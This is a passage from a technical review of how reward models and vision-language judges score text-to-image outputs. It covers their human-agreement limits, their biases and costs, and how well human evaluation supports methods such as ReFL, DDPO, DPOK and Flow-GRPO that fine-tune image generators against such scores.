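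| Dataset | Who judged | Comparisons | Source of images | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Trained annotators from a data company | 137,000 | DiffusionDB | Overall ranking, after grades for separate qualities |
| Pick-a-Pic (first version) | Users of a web application | 584,000 | A few diffusion models | Which image they preferred for their own prompt |
| HPDv2 | Hired annotators, one per training ranking and ten per test ranking | 798,000 | Nine generators and some photographs | Overall ranking |
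| MHP | 170 crowd workers, three per pair | 918,000 | Nine generators | Aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt, and overall quality |
| HPDv3 | 9 to 19 screened annotators per pair, plus Midjourney users | 1.17 million | 16 generators and high-quality photographs | Overall choice |

The totals measure different things. HPDv2's 645,090 training comparisons come from 107,515 rankings of four images, each by one person, so they contain far less independent information than 645,090 separate judgments would. HPDv3 counts a pair once even when 19 people judged it. Some of these papers also call their annotators experts, but ImageReward's experts were people who had read the instructions and mostly had some college education.

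Pick-a-Pic's users have a clear advantage over hired annotators because they know what they wanted from the prompt. But nobody trained them or double-checked their choices, and people who try an image generator for fun may not be typical of everyone who uses one.

MPS can give a separate score for each of the four qualities, which makes it useful for checking a steered model's faithfulness on its own. It takes a list of words describing the quality, such as "light", "color" and "clarity" for aesthetics, and uses them to focus on the relevant parts of the prompt. However, 80% of the pairs in MHP come from two different generators, which are less alike than a steered model and its original.

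### What a held-out score can mean

ImageReward's accuracy of 65.1% is better than it looks, because two of its annotators agreed only 65.3% of the time. A scorer can exceed that rate of agreement because it can learn which image most people prefer, while each person's choices also contain their own quirks and mistakes.

If 70% of people prefer image A in each pair, two randomly chosen people will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A perfect scorer, which always picks A, will match 70% of individual choices but 90% of majority votes among nine people. Accuracy figures from two datasets are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same number of people per label.

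When annotators agree 65.3% of the time, the maximum accuracy a model can reach in predicting one person's choice is between 65.3% and 77.7%. The lower figure applies if people all agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, and the higher one applies if every pair is equally divisive. ImageReward's accuracy could therefore be close to that maximum or more than 12 points below it.

The evidence is mixed on how much reward models can still improve. MPS had the highest accuracy of nine scorers on ImageReward's test set, but it reached only 67.5% despite training on almost seven times as many pairs as ImageReward. That suggests accuracy on this test set can't go much higher. However, when Xu and colleagues compared several judges with their own researchers' choices, the annotators' majority verdict matched those choices 73.4% of the time and ImageReward 64.5%, so there was still room to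 improve on ImageReward.

HPSv2 picks the preferred image in 83.3% of HPDv2's test pairs, even though Ma and colleagues put the average "convergence" of the dataset's raters at only 59.9%. Pooling votes helps explain the gap, because ten people ranked each test group and their combined view is easier to predict than one person's. Many of the pairs are also easy. An aesthetic predictor gets 76.8% of all the test pairs right without using the prompt.

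For HPDv3, agreement among annotators rose to 76.5%, partly because candidates had to match the choices of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs to take part. Someone who guessed would pass this test 0.6% of the time, so it keeps out careless people. But someone who judged every pair carefully and agreed with the artists 65% of the time would pass only 12% of the time. The team then trained HPSv3 on pairs where the annotators' confidence was above 95%. The test and the confidence threshold make the labels cleaner, but they also remove many of the people and pairs that would have shown real differences in taste.

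### Older scorers on newer images

*DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of nine scorers on four test sets, of which HPDv3 covers the most recent generators.

| Scorer | HPDv3 test | HPDv2 test | Pick-a-Pic test | ImageReward test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-Reward | 77.6% | 85.6% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 85.4% | 65.1% | 66.8% |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 79.8% | 70.5% | 61.6% |
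| HPSv2 | 65.3% | 83.3% | 63.8% | 65.7% |
| MPS | 64.3% | 83.5% | 63.1% | 67.5% |
| HPS (first version) | 63.8% | 77.6% | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 59.9% | 76.8% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| ImageReward | 58.6% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| CLIP | 48.6% | 65.1% | 60.8% | 57.1% |

HPSv2's accuracy falls by 18 points between HPDv2 and HPDv3, and CLIP does no better than guessing on HPDv3. HPSv3 gets 76.9% of the HPDv3 pairs right, so they can be judged, but it learned from the same kind of annotators and images. The older scorers' drop therefore reflects both their outdated training images and the possibly different standards of HPDv3's screened annotators. PickScore similarly has the best result of any scorer on Pick-a-Pic but a much weaker one on ImageReward's test.

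DiT-Reward is built on an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, instead of a network that matches pictures with captions. It compresses the image into a latent, adds a very small amount of noise so that the latent resembles what the generator normally processes, and reads the generator's internal activity at four layers. A small added network turns that activity into a score. Trained on the same data as HPSv3, DiT-Reward beat it on all four tests, but by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points. On ImageReward's 6,399 pairs, a lead of 0.2 points could easily be due to chance.

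A harder test comes from Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. Its text-to-image part has 1,000 pairs from generators such as Imagen 4, GPT-image-1 and FLUX. Three professional annotators, paid $85 an hour, judged each pair without knowing which generator made which image. CLIP-based scores and older reward models did badly:

| Judge | All pairs | Both images from one generator | Images from two generators |
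|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 70.4% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 66.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 59.1% | 71.0% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% | – | – |
| PickScore | 58.6% | – | – |
| HPSv2 | 54.7% | – | – |
| ImageReward | 54.0% | – | – |
| CLIPScore | 51.0% | – | – |

Hu and colleagues suggest that the older scorers fail because they were trained on images from earlier generators. This is probably part of the reason, but the benchmark is also hard by design. Before people saw the pairs, nine vision-language models judged each one twice, and the team discarded any pair on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. After people judged the rest, the team dropped pairs on which the annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference, which left about half. The annotators' agreement of 95.3% on the remaining pairs is largely a result of this selection, so it doesn't show that people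 usually agree about modern images.

The first filter removed pairs on which the nine models agreed, whether or not people would have agreed with them. If all nine shared a mistake, such as favouring glossy skin, the benchmark would have lost the pairs that best revealed it. GPT-5 was one of the nine and Gemini 3 Pro was not, so the filter may also have made the test slightly easier for Gemini.

### General models as judges

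The top three judges in the table are general vision-language models that received no special training on image preferences. The researcher gives the model the prompt, two images and a list of criteria, and asks which image is better. The answer can depend on which image comes first, so Hu and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses the same instructions, again in both orders, to compare a fine-tuned generator with the original version.

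These models are much worse at grading images one at a time than at comparing them. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash picked the right image in 70.8% of pairs on the same benchmark when it saw both images together, but its separate grades gave the right order only 36.6% of the time. That is so far below 50% that many pairs probably received equal grades and ties counted as errors. The paper also reports 62.1% for the separate grades, which may treat ties more leniently but is still well below 70.8%. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that a general model's grades also vary from one query to the next. Both problems matter for steering because many training methods need a grade for each image.

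Some newer reward models combine the two approaches by training a small vision-language model to explain its verdicts. RationalRewards, which has 8 billion parameters, critiques faithfulness, visual quality and lettering before giving grades. Human critiques would be expensive, so Wang and colleagues showed a larger model existing image pairs with the human choice and had it explain that choice. They kept only the explanations, about 72%, from which the larger model could recover the human choice without seeing the label.

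RationalRewards reached 64.2% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 59.4% for the model it started from. An otherwise similar model whose training explanations came without the human choices reached 57.4%. The gain therefore depended on the human choices, even though a machine wrote all the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 70.5% on this benchmark, so Wang and colleagues are too generous in calling the RationalRewards result competitive with it.

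*RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having the model write a new marking scheme for every prompt. For a shop window with the word "OPEN" on it, the scheme might give the objects a weight of 0.5, the lettering 0.3 and realism 0.2. If image A scores 4, 1 and 3 out of 4 on these, and image B scores 3, 4 and 3, B wins with a weighted total of 3.3 to A's 2.9. A reader can see that the lettering decided the result, which is impossible with a single unexplained score. The marking scheme may still not reflect what people cared about.

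The 9-billion-parameter version of RubricRM scored 72.0%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 70.8% and GPT-5.4 at 67.5%. Kan and colleagues list Gemini 3.1 Pro at 74.4%, but that score may belong to the older Gemini 3 Pro, because Hu and colleagues gave the same figure for that model and the two papers' image-editing figures also match. Either way, the best results barely changed between the end of 2025 and August 2026, although a small specialised model nearly caught up with the best large general one.

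Some of the remaining errors are in the labels. Kan and colleagues had three experts check GenAI-Bench, an older set of about 1,700 pairs, and kept only the pairs where all three agreed with the original label. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 73.9% to 84.8%, and HPSv2's from 68.8% to 78.1%. The check removed wrong labels and mismatched images, but it also removed pairs on which reasonable people disagree, and the results don't show how much each contributed to the gains.

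General models do far better on narrow factual questions than on overall preference. In *KnowVis*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matched people's answers 98.4% of the time on checklist questions about whether images showed what the prompt required. Agreement this high is easier to reach if most of the answers are the same. Still, a model that can reliably check for a required detail may judge faithfulness well but be mediocre at predicting which picture people will like.

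### From pairs of images to pairs of generators

A scorer with modest accuracy on single pairs can still rank generators well, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Let a be the scorer's accuracy and δ the true margin between two generators. If the scorer makes mistakes equally often in both directions, its measured win rate will be

50% + (2a − 1) × δ

A scorer with 70% accuracy shrinks a generator's margin over 50% to 40% of its true size. If people prefer one generator's image in 75% of pairs, the scorer will give it a win rate of 60%, which is clear after a few hundred pairs. A true win rate of 55% becomes 52%, which takes about 6,600 pairs to detect with 90% power instead of 1,050. Automatic scores are so easy to collect that the extra pairs would hardly matter if the scorer's errors really did cancel.

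ImageReward is an example of the first case. Its average scores put six generators in the same order as the researchers' rankings, a rank correlation of 1.00, compared with 0.60 for CLIP and 0.09 for FID. The generators ranged from 507 wins to 74, so most of the differences were large. The top two averaged 0.261 and 0.246, a difference of 0.015. If individual scores vary by about one point, the standard error of that difference is around 0.045 with 1,000 images per generator, so ImageReward may have ordered these two correctly by luck. On captions from COCO, ImageReward moved DALL-E 2 from third place to first, but nobody collected human rankings for those captions.

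The cancellation fails when a scorer has a consistent bias that people don't share. Suppose it agrees with people on 75% of the pairs in which they prefer the original generator, but only 65% of those in which they prefer the steered one, perhaps because it gives lower scores to the steered images' softer colours. Its overall accuracy is still about 70%. If the steered model's true win rate is 75%, the scorer will measure 55% and identify the right winner. If the true win rate is 55%, it will measure 47% and identify the wrong one. Scoring more pairs will narrow the confidence interval around 47% without correcting the error.

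Hu and colleagues provide evidence that errors repeat. They asked vision-language models for nine verdicts on each pair and took the majority. Across all four tasks in the benchmark, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 71.3% to 72.5% but didn't help the Qwen3-VL models. If errors had been independent across verdicts, nine votes would have raised Gemini's accuracy to about 92%. The model therefore makes most of its mistakes every time it sees the pair, which rules out random noise as the main cause but doesn't prove that the mistakes favour one generator over another.

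Adding different scorers may not solve the problem either, because many of them share data. HPSv3, DiT-Reward, RationalRewards and RubricRM were all trained partly on HPDv3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the marking schemes used to train RubricRM. If all four score the steered model higher, that is much weaker evidence than the same result from four independent groups of people.

Every judge whose results Hu and colleagues split into same-generator and different-generator pairs did worse when both images came from one generator, by 5 to 12 points on text-to-image pairs. This also makes steering harder to test, because a lightly steered model usually makes images very similar to the original's, so comparing the two is closer to the same-generator case. Judges' mistakes matter less when they select among several images, since choosing the second-best image does little harm. When GPT-5 picked the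 best of eight FLUX images for each prompt, FLUX's score on GenAI-Bench rose from 73% to 79%, although that score also comes from an automatic measure.

### Whose preferences the score represents

A single score treats disagreement as noise, even when it comes from groups with different tastes. If 60% of people like dramatic lighting, 40% like natural lighting, and everyone follows their taste 90% of the time, the dramatic image will win 58% of the votes. A standard reward model will learn to give it a slightly higher score, and will then match 90% of the first group's choices and 10% of the second's. Its overall accuracy of 58% would suggest that the choices are nearly random. A scorer that also used each person's group could reach 90%. The accuracy ceiling set by human disagreement therefore applies only to scorers that ignore who is judging.

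A generator trained on the pooled score would learn to give everyone dramatic lighting. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) criticise fixed preference pairs for this reason and propose reward models that accept a description of what a particular user wants. *Personalize at Test Time* instead uses the user's own past choices.

Regional differences are harder to measure because few datasets record where the raters live. Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model*, tested four reward models on images from SEA-VL, a collection about Southeast Asian culture that includes human ratings. They drew 500 random pairs in which people had rated one image higher, and checked how often each reward model also scored that image higher.

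| Reward model | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| VisionReward-Image | 46.6% |
| UnifiedReward | 44.2% |
| ImageReward | 39.4% |
| HPSv2 | 38.4% |

All four did worse than chance, ImageReward and HPSv2 by about five standard errors. This would be stronger evidence that the scorers favour something the region's raters disliked if the two images in each pair shared a prompt, but Cahyawijaya and colleagues don't state that they did. Reward models are trained to compare images for the same prompt, so their scores may not be comparable between, say, a temple and a bowl of noodles. The test also included no raters or images from elsewhere for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the failure is regional.

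A better test would compare images for the same prompt and have people from several regions judge all of them. The result is still a good reason to check a scorer before using it on unfamiliar material. Cahyawijaya and colleagues then filtered their training images with UnifiedReward because it was fast and nearly as accurate as the best of the four, even though, excluding ties, it disagreed with people more often than it agreed.

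*Seeing Through Preferences* (Bansal, Srivastava and Karande, 2026) presents PrefLens, a method that tries to recover "local preference neighborhoods". Each neighbourhood consists of altered versions of one image that a person preferred, so the term does not refer to differences between people. PrefLens changes the image's appearance, structure or visual quality while mostly keeping its content, then uses ImageReward and an aesthetic score to select a varied set of the altered versions. The original counts as the winner against each of them, so one human choice produces many training pairs.

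This can extend a small dataset, and the pairs isolate fine visual differences that ordinary comparisons often miss. But the method assumes, without asking anyone, that people prefer the original to the altered versions. If some people would prefer the picture with softer contrast, the method will record the opposite. Bansal and colleagues' neighbourhoods describe variation among images, so they don't show how tastes vary among people.

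### What a judgement costs, and when to ask people

Automatic scores cost far less than human ratings. The labelling bill in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* was under $20. If that covered all 232,000 images, one scorer's comparison of two images cost less than 0.004 cents, compared with 5 cents for a cheap human rating. General vision-language models cost more because they are larger, often write out their reasoning and have to be run twice on each pair. A scorer used during training also has to be fast enough to keep up. DiT-Reward runs 1.65 times as fast as HPSv3 when it shares a latent space with the generator, because it can score the latent without first turning it into a picture.

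Careful human labels can cost far more than 5 cents. At the $85 an hour that Hu and colleagues paid, a two-minute judgement would cost $2.83. If three people judged each pair and half the pairs were discarded, each usable pair would cost about $17, or $17,000 for the 1,000 text-to-image pairs. Anyone can then reuse the labels to test new scorers at almost no cost.

A scorer is usually the sensible choice for sorting thousands of candidate images or dropping clearly bad checkpoints. Evaluations still need human raters when two generators are close in quality, when the images come from a generator newer than those in the scorer's training data, or when the intended users differ from the people who made the original choices. Human raters are especially necessary when developers trained the generator to raise the same score, since it may have learned to produce images that the scorer overrates.

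Evaluators can also check a scorer against human judgements before relying on it. They should use images from the two generators being compared and count errors in favour of each generator separately. About 900 human-judged pairs would be enough to estimate the scorer's accuracy to within three percentage points and usually to detect a ten-point difference between the two error rates. But 900 judgements are nearly enough to detect a 55% win rate without a scorer. The check therefore saves human work only if its result holds for later comparisons, which becomes less certain the more the generator changes.

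## Experiments that fine-tune a generator through a reward model

The main methods for training a generator against a reward model use the score to determine how much to imitate an image, which pixels to change, or which random steps during generation to make more likely. Only some of the papers that introduced these methods include human evaluations of the results.

### Imitating the images that score well

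The simplest method, reward-weighted training, treats the generator's own images as new training data and gives more weight to the good ones. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, generated 27,528 images from 2,700 simple prompts about counts, colours and backgrounds. People marked each image good or bad for faithfulness. About 70% of the images passed on colour but only 34% on counting. The team trained a reward model on these answers, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to minimise

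L = −E[r(x, z) · log p(x | z)] − β · E_real[log p(x | z)]

Here x is an image, z its prompt, r the reward model's score and p the probability the generator gives the image. The first average is over generated images, and the second is over 625,000 captioned web images, which help keep the generator's output natural.

In practice, the ordinary denoising error replaces −log p. Suppose one image has a score of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the network predicts the noise added to each with a squared error of 0.2. Multiplying each error by the image's score gives contributions of 0.18 and 0.02 to the loss, so the generator learns nine times as much from the first image. It still learns a little from the low-scoring image, which Xu and colleagues consider the method's main weakness.

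Lee and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model on 120 prompts, half of them with objects that the human feedback didn't cover. Nine people compared anonymous sets of images from the fine-tuned and original models, and could declare a tie. On faithfulness, at least seven of the nine chose the fine-tuned model in 50% of comparisons. The paper's headline improvement of 47 points implies that they chose the original in about 3%. On fidelity, the original won 15% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model won 10%. With one comparison per prompt, that is 18 wins against 12, a difference that could easily be chance. But FID also got worse, from 13.97 to 16.76, and some of the new images were oversaturated.

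The same paper also compares fine-tuning with best-of-N selection, in which the original model generated 16 images per prompt and the reward model picked four. Fine-tuning beat selection on faithfulness by 20% to 10%, but lost on fidelity by 3% to 20%. With 120 prompts, the difference in faithfulness is not quite significant, while the difference in fidelity is clear. Selection therefore produced better-looking images and most of the improvement in faithfulness without training the generator, although it required generating four times as many images per request.

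### Passing the gradient back through the scorer

Reward-weighted training takes only a weight from the score, so it doesn't tell the generator what was wrong with an image. A reward model is itself a neural network, however, and a program can calculate how its score would change if each pixel changed. ReFL, the method that Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, follows these slopes back into the generator's weights. Its loss is

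L = λ · E[φ(r(y, g(y)))]

where g(y) is the image generated for prompt y, φ turns a high score into a low loss, and λ is 0.001. ReFL alternates this with ordinary training on real images.

Following the slopes through all 40 denoising steps would take a great deal of memory. Xu and colleagues looked for a shortcut by scoring the estimated finished image at every step. Up to step 15 all the scores were low, but after step 30 the good images generally stood out from the bad. One update therefore works like this:

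1. The program starts from random noise and runs, say, 33 steps without recording the calculations.
2. It runs the 34th step with recording on, jumps straight to an estimate of the finished image, and scores it.
3. It traces the slope of the score back through the reward model, the decoder and that one denoising step, then adjusts the generator's weights.

ReFL picks the recorded step at random from the last ten, because always using the final step made training unstable. It gets much more information from each image than reward-weighted training does, but it only works with a scorer that has usable gradients, so it can't use a person's click or a count from an object detector.

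The 58.8% win rate against Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 466 user prompts came from a comparison of several methods. The team also used 90 deliberately challenging prompts.

| Method | Win rate against the original, user prompts | Win rate, challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| Training on filtered images, with bad ones labelled as "weird" | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| RAFT (training on top-scoring images), one round | 49.9% | 42.3% |
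| RAFT, three rounds | 21.0% | 26.2% |
| Reward-weighted training | 39.5% | 43.3% |

The paper doesn't give a margin of error, but we can roughly estimate one from its win totals. The seven models in the comparison, which included a two-round version of RAFT, won 7,784 pairs on the user prompts. One ranking of seven images for each of 466 prompts would contain 9,786 pairs, so the total fits one ranking per prompt with a fifth of the pairs tied. The 58.8% would then be based on about 370 untied pairs, with a 95% interval of about 54% to 64%. ReFL's advantage is probably real, but its inventors may have judged their own method. The paper says that the procedure matched its earlier ranking of six generators, for which the researchers were the raters.

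The poor result for reward-weighted training doesn't necessarily contradict Lee and colleagues. The prompts were different, and Lee and colleagues found an improvement in faithfulness to the prompt, while these raters gave an overall preference, so a loss of image fidelity would count against the method.

ReFL's improvement also looks modest compared with using ImageReward to select images, since the selected images beat random ones 77.1% of the time. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the images and raters were different, but they suggest that fine-tuning achieved only part of the improvement possible through selection with the same scorer.

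### Denoising as a series of actions

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, making actions that led to high rewards more likely. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to image generation with a method called DDPO. Each denoising step is an action that turns a noisy image into a slightly cleaner one, and the model receives the reward when the image is finished.

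The probability of a whole image is too hard to calculate, but the probability of a single step is easy. The sampler draws the next image from a bell curve whose centre μ the network predicts and whose width σ is known. DDPO maximises the average reward, E[r], whose slope is

E[r · Σ_t ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)]

where c is the prompt and ∇ means the slope with respect to the network's weights.

For example, the network might predict a centre of 0.30 for one number in the latent at one step. If σ is 0.2 and random noise moves the number to 0.50, the slope of log p with respect to the centre is (0.50 − 0.30)/0.2², or 5. If the finished image scores 1.2 standard deviations above the average for its prompt, the program pushes the centre up with a strength of 1.2 × 5 = 6. If the image scores 1.2 standard deviations below the average, the program pushes the centre down with the same strength.

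Most of these random movements have nothing to do with the score, so a single image gives a very noisy signal. DDPO therefore averages over 256 images per round. It needs only the score, not its gradient, so it can work with any reward, even the size of the image file.

Black and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts naming 45 common animals, using an aesthetic predictor as the reward. DDPO raised the score more than reward-weighted training did. For "wolf", the average score over 50 images rose from 5.95 to 6.63, but the images changed from realistic pictures to artistic drawings. The predictor was trained on human ratings in which the top images were mostly artwork, so it may simply score drawings higher. No human raters took part in the experiment, and someone who wants a photograph of a wolf could well prefer the original model.

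Another experiment used a vision-language model to describe each image, and rewarded the generator when the description matched the prompt. The original generator never succeeded with "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have given it no successes to reinforce. The generator improved when the team trained it on many animals and activities together. Nearly all the images also became more cartoon-like, although the reward was not designed to encourage this.

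Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, independently developed a similar method with a penalty for moving away from the original generator. It minimises

E[−α · r + β · Σ_t KL(p_new ‖ p_original)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. For two bell curves of equal width, it is (μ_new − μ_original)²/2σ². In the example above, moving the centre from 0.30 to 0.34 gives a penalty of 0.02 before weighting by β, and moving it twice as far gives 0.08. In each update, the program generates ten images, scores them with ImageReward, shifts the centres as DDPO does, and pulls them back towards those of the original model.

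Fan and colleagues used DPOK to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately for each of four prompts, such as "Four wolves in the park". They compared it with supervised fine-tuning, a version of reward-weighted training with a penalty similar to DPOK's. Both methods used 20,000 images per prompt. Eight people then judged anonymous sets of four images, made from the same seeds, for faithfulness to the prompt and image quality. They saw 160 images per model, made 320 judgements on each question, and preferred DPOK on both.

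This is good evidence that DPOK makes better use of the same number of images on those four prompts. The raters didn't compare DPOK with the original model, so we don't know how often people would prefer it. Anyone who could pick a good image from the first few dozen also has little reason to generate 20,000 to improve results on one prompt.

Fan and colleagues also trained on larger sets of prompts, but evaluated these runs only with automatic scores. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on 104 COCO captions and from 0.13 to 0.58 on 183 DrawBench prompts, but the generator had been trained to raise that score on those same prompts. A separate aesthetic score rose by only 0.04 on each set. This suggests that training did no obvious damage, but it is weak evidence of a general improvement.

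### Comparing images within a group

A score of 21 may be excellent for a difficult prompt and poor for an easy one. DDPO allows for this by keeping a running average for every prompt. Group-relative methods instead generate several images for the same prompt at once and compare each with the rest. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, brought this approach to flow models. Each image receives an advantage:

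A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose that four images for one prompt have scores with a mean of 21.6 and a standard deviation of 0.72.

| Image | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6 | 1.0 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 21.8 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 21.4 | −0.2 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 20.6 | −1.0 | −1.39 |

The program then adjusts the weights to maximise the average, over all steps and images, of

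min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL

where ρ is the new probability of a denoising step divided by its old probability. The update makes the steps that led to images 1 and 2 more likely, and those that led to images 3 and 4 less likely. The clip function removes any incentive to push ρ beyond a small range around 1 in the helpful direction. If the images always come from the current model, ρ is 1 and clipping has no effect. As *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out, what remains is a policy gradient with a KL penalty, which makes the method a close relative of DPOK.

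Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate tiny differences in score. If the four scores were 21.61, 21.60, 21.60 and 21.59, the advantages would be 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A difference of 0.02 between almost identical images would then affect the generator's training as much as a difference of two points. Reward models often misrank even pairs with a clear winner, so a lot of this training signal would be noise.

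Flow models raise another problem because their usual sampler adds no fresh noise, so there are no random steps for training to make more or less likely. During training, Liu and colleagues replaced it with a sampler that adds noise at each step and corrects the direction, which in theory keeps the overall distribution of images the same. They also cut the number of sampling steps during training from 40 to ten, which made training more than four times as fast. The resulting images were visibly worse, but their scores still showed which were better.

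The base model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and training used groups of 24 images. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95% on GenEval, where an object detector checks counts, colours and positions, and from 59% to 92% on writing requested text. The detector supplied both the training reward and the test result, but the training set excluded the test prompts. Accuracy also rose from 64% to 90% on kinds of object absent from training, and the model improved on six of the seven qualities in a separate benchmark. This is strong evidence that training made the model more faithful to checkable requests. The evaluation had no human raters, so it doesn't show whether people liked the images more.

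DiffusionNFT, which Zheng, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, dispenses with the probabilities of individual steps. The program scores finished images, adds noise to them as in ordinary training, and minimises

r · (v⁺ − v)² + (1 − r) · (v⁻ − v)²

Here r is the score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and v is the true direction from image to noise. In the simplest version, v⁺ is the new network's prediction and v⁻ is its reflection around the old network's prediction. Suppose the old prediction is 0.30 and v is 0.50. If r is 0.9, the loss is lowest when the new prediction is 0.46, so the generator learns to imitate the image. If r is 0.1, the best prediction is 0.14, so it learns to avoid the image. Reward-weighted training would still imitate this low-scoring image slightly. Zheng and colleagues report a rise from 0.24 to 0.98 on GenEval, which is also an automatic measure.

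### When the training score is also the judge

Evaluating a generator by the score it was trained to raise is circular. A higher score shows that the training algorithm works, but not that people prefer the images. Flow-GRPO's preference experiment used PickScore as the reward and raised it from 21.72 to 23.31 on the test prompts. Treated as a Bradley–Terry difference, this gain implies that people would choose the new images about 83% of the time, but the paper has no human votes to check that estimate.

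Adding other metrics helps only to a limited extent. Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore with and without the KL penalty, then used five metrics to score images generated from the DrawBench prompts.

| Score | Original | Trained with KL penalty | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (the training score) | 22.34 | 23.53 | 23.56 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 3.66 | 3.57 |
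| Aesthetic predictor | 5.39 | 5.92 | 6.15 |
| DeQA (blur, damaged texture and similar faults) | 4.07 | 4.22 | 4.16 |

Without the penalty, the model collapsed into a single style, and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures. It still scored higher than the original model on all five measures. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because PickScore overlaps with the other measures. A simpler explanation is that each score is computed from one image at a time, so none of them can detect a loss of variety.

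Separate scores are better at detecting damage to individual images. When the team trained on the GenEval reward without the penalty, GenEval accuracy still reached 95%, but DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77 and ImageReward from 0.87 to 0.44. A second score is therefore useful for detecting broken images, but it is a weak substitute for asking people which of two good images they prefer.

Papers don't always separate the score used for training from the other scores they report. *OP-GRPO* (2026), a more efficient variant of Flow-GRPO, lists PickScore among its "unseen metrics". PickScore was unseen in the experiments on counting and lettering, but it was the training reward in the preference experiment.

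| Method | Who or what judged | Compared with | Result | Was the training score a judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted training | 9 people per comparison, 120 prompts | Original | Much better faithfulness, slightly worse fidelity | Not in the human test |
| ReFL | People, probably the researchers, 556 prompts | Original | Won 58.8% and 58.5% | Not in the human test |
| DDPO | Automatic scores only | Original and reward-weighted training | Higher reward | Yes |
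| DPOK, four prompts | 8 people per comparison | Supervised fine-tuning | Preferred on both questions | Not in the human test |
| DPOK, larger prompt sets | Automatic scores only | Original | ImageReward up by 0.33 and 0.45 | Yes |
| Flow-GRPO | Automatic scores only | Original and other training methods | PickScore up by 1.59 | Yes |
| DiffusionNFT | Automatic scores only | Original and Flow-GRPO | GenEval up from 0.24 to 0.98 | Yes |

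The newer methods thus have less evidence from human judges than the first ones did. Cost is a poor reason for this, since the human judgements for a test that can detect a 55% win rate can cost as little as $53, while Flow-GRPO's training used 24 data-centre GPUs.

### What a controlled comparison needs

Replacing the automatic judge with people solves only part of the problem, because a generator can also win through differences unrelated to the training method. A controlled comparison keeps five things the same.

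- **Base model.** Both methods have to start from the same weights, or the better starting point may win.
- **Prompts.** Both models need the same test prompts, none of which either has trained on.
- **Sampler.** The number of steps and the other settings have to match. Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT both start from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but the first reports a starting GenEval score of 0.63 and the second 0.24. The lower figure comes from switching off guidance, a setting that strengthens the prompt's influence on the image. Comparing the two gains directly would therefore be misleading.
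- **Computing budget.** This includes the images generated for training, the calls to the reward model and the effort spent on tuning.
- **Seeds.** Giving both models the same starting noise removes some of the luck from each pair. Researchers should also repeat the training itself.

The ReFL comparison is well controlled in most respects. Every method used the same base model, reward model, sampler and learning rate, and trained once through 20,000 examples. But the methods didn't necessarily use the same amount of computing, since ReFL has to generate images and compute gradients through the reward model as it trains. The shared learning rate may also have suited some methods better than others. Black and colleagues found that a method that trains only a small set of added weights needed a higher rate to match full fine-tuning.

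DPOK's human test is the better controlled of the two because it matched the base model, prompts, seeds and number of training images. However, it covers only four prompts, which were used for both training and testing. Black and colleagues later reported higher scores than DPOK on the same four prompts. That comparison is weaker because they copied DPOK's numbers from its paper, used different settings and trained one model on all four prompts instead of one per prompt.

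Flow-GRPO compared its method with other training methods, using the same number of images per group for each. Its method outperformed the strongest alternative, an online version of DPO, even after an important setting of that alternative was tuned, which makes the result more convincing. But the comparison used the training reward as its measure, so it shows which method raises that score most, not which method's images people would choose.

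*Draw and Tell* (2026) provides a good template for comparing generators. In each blind comparison, a judge that sees no other pair compares two images made with the same prompt and seed. One part uses only prompts that every compared model got right with all four seeds, so that differences in faithfulness don't decide a test of fine detail. This left 216 prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The judge was Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, but the same design would work with people.

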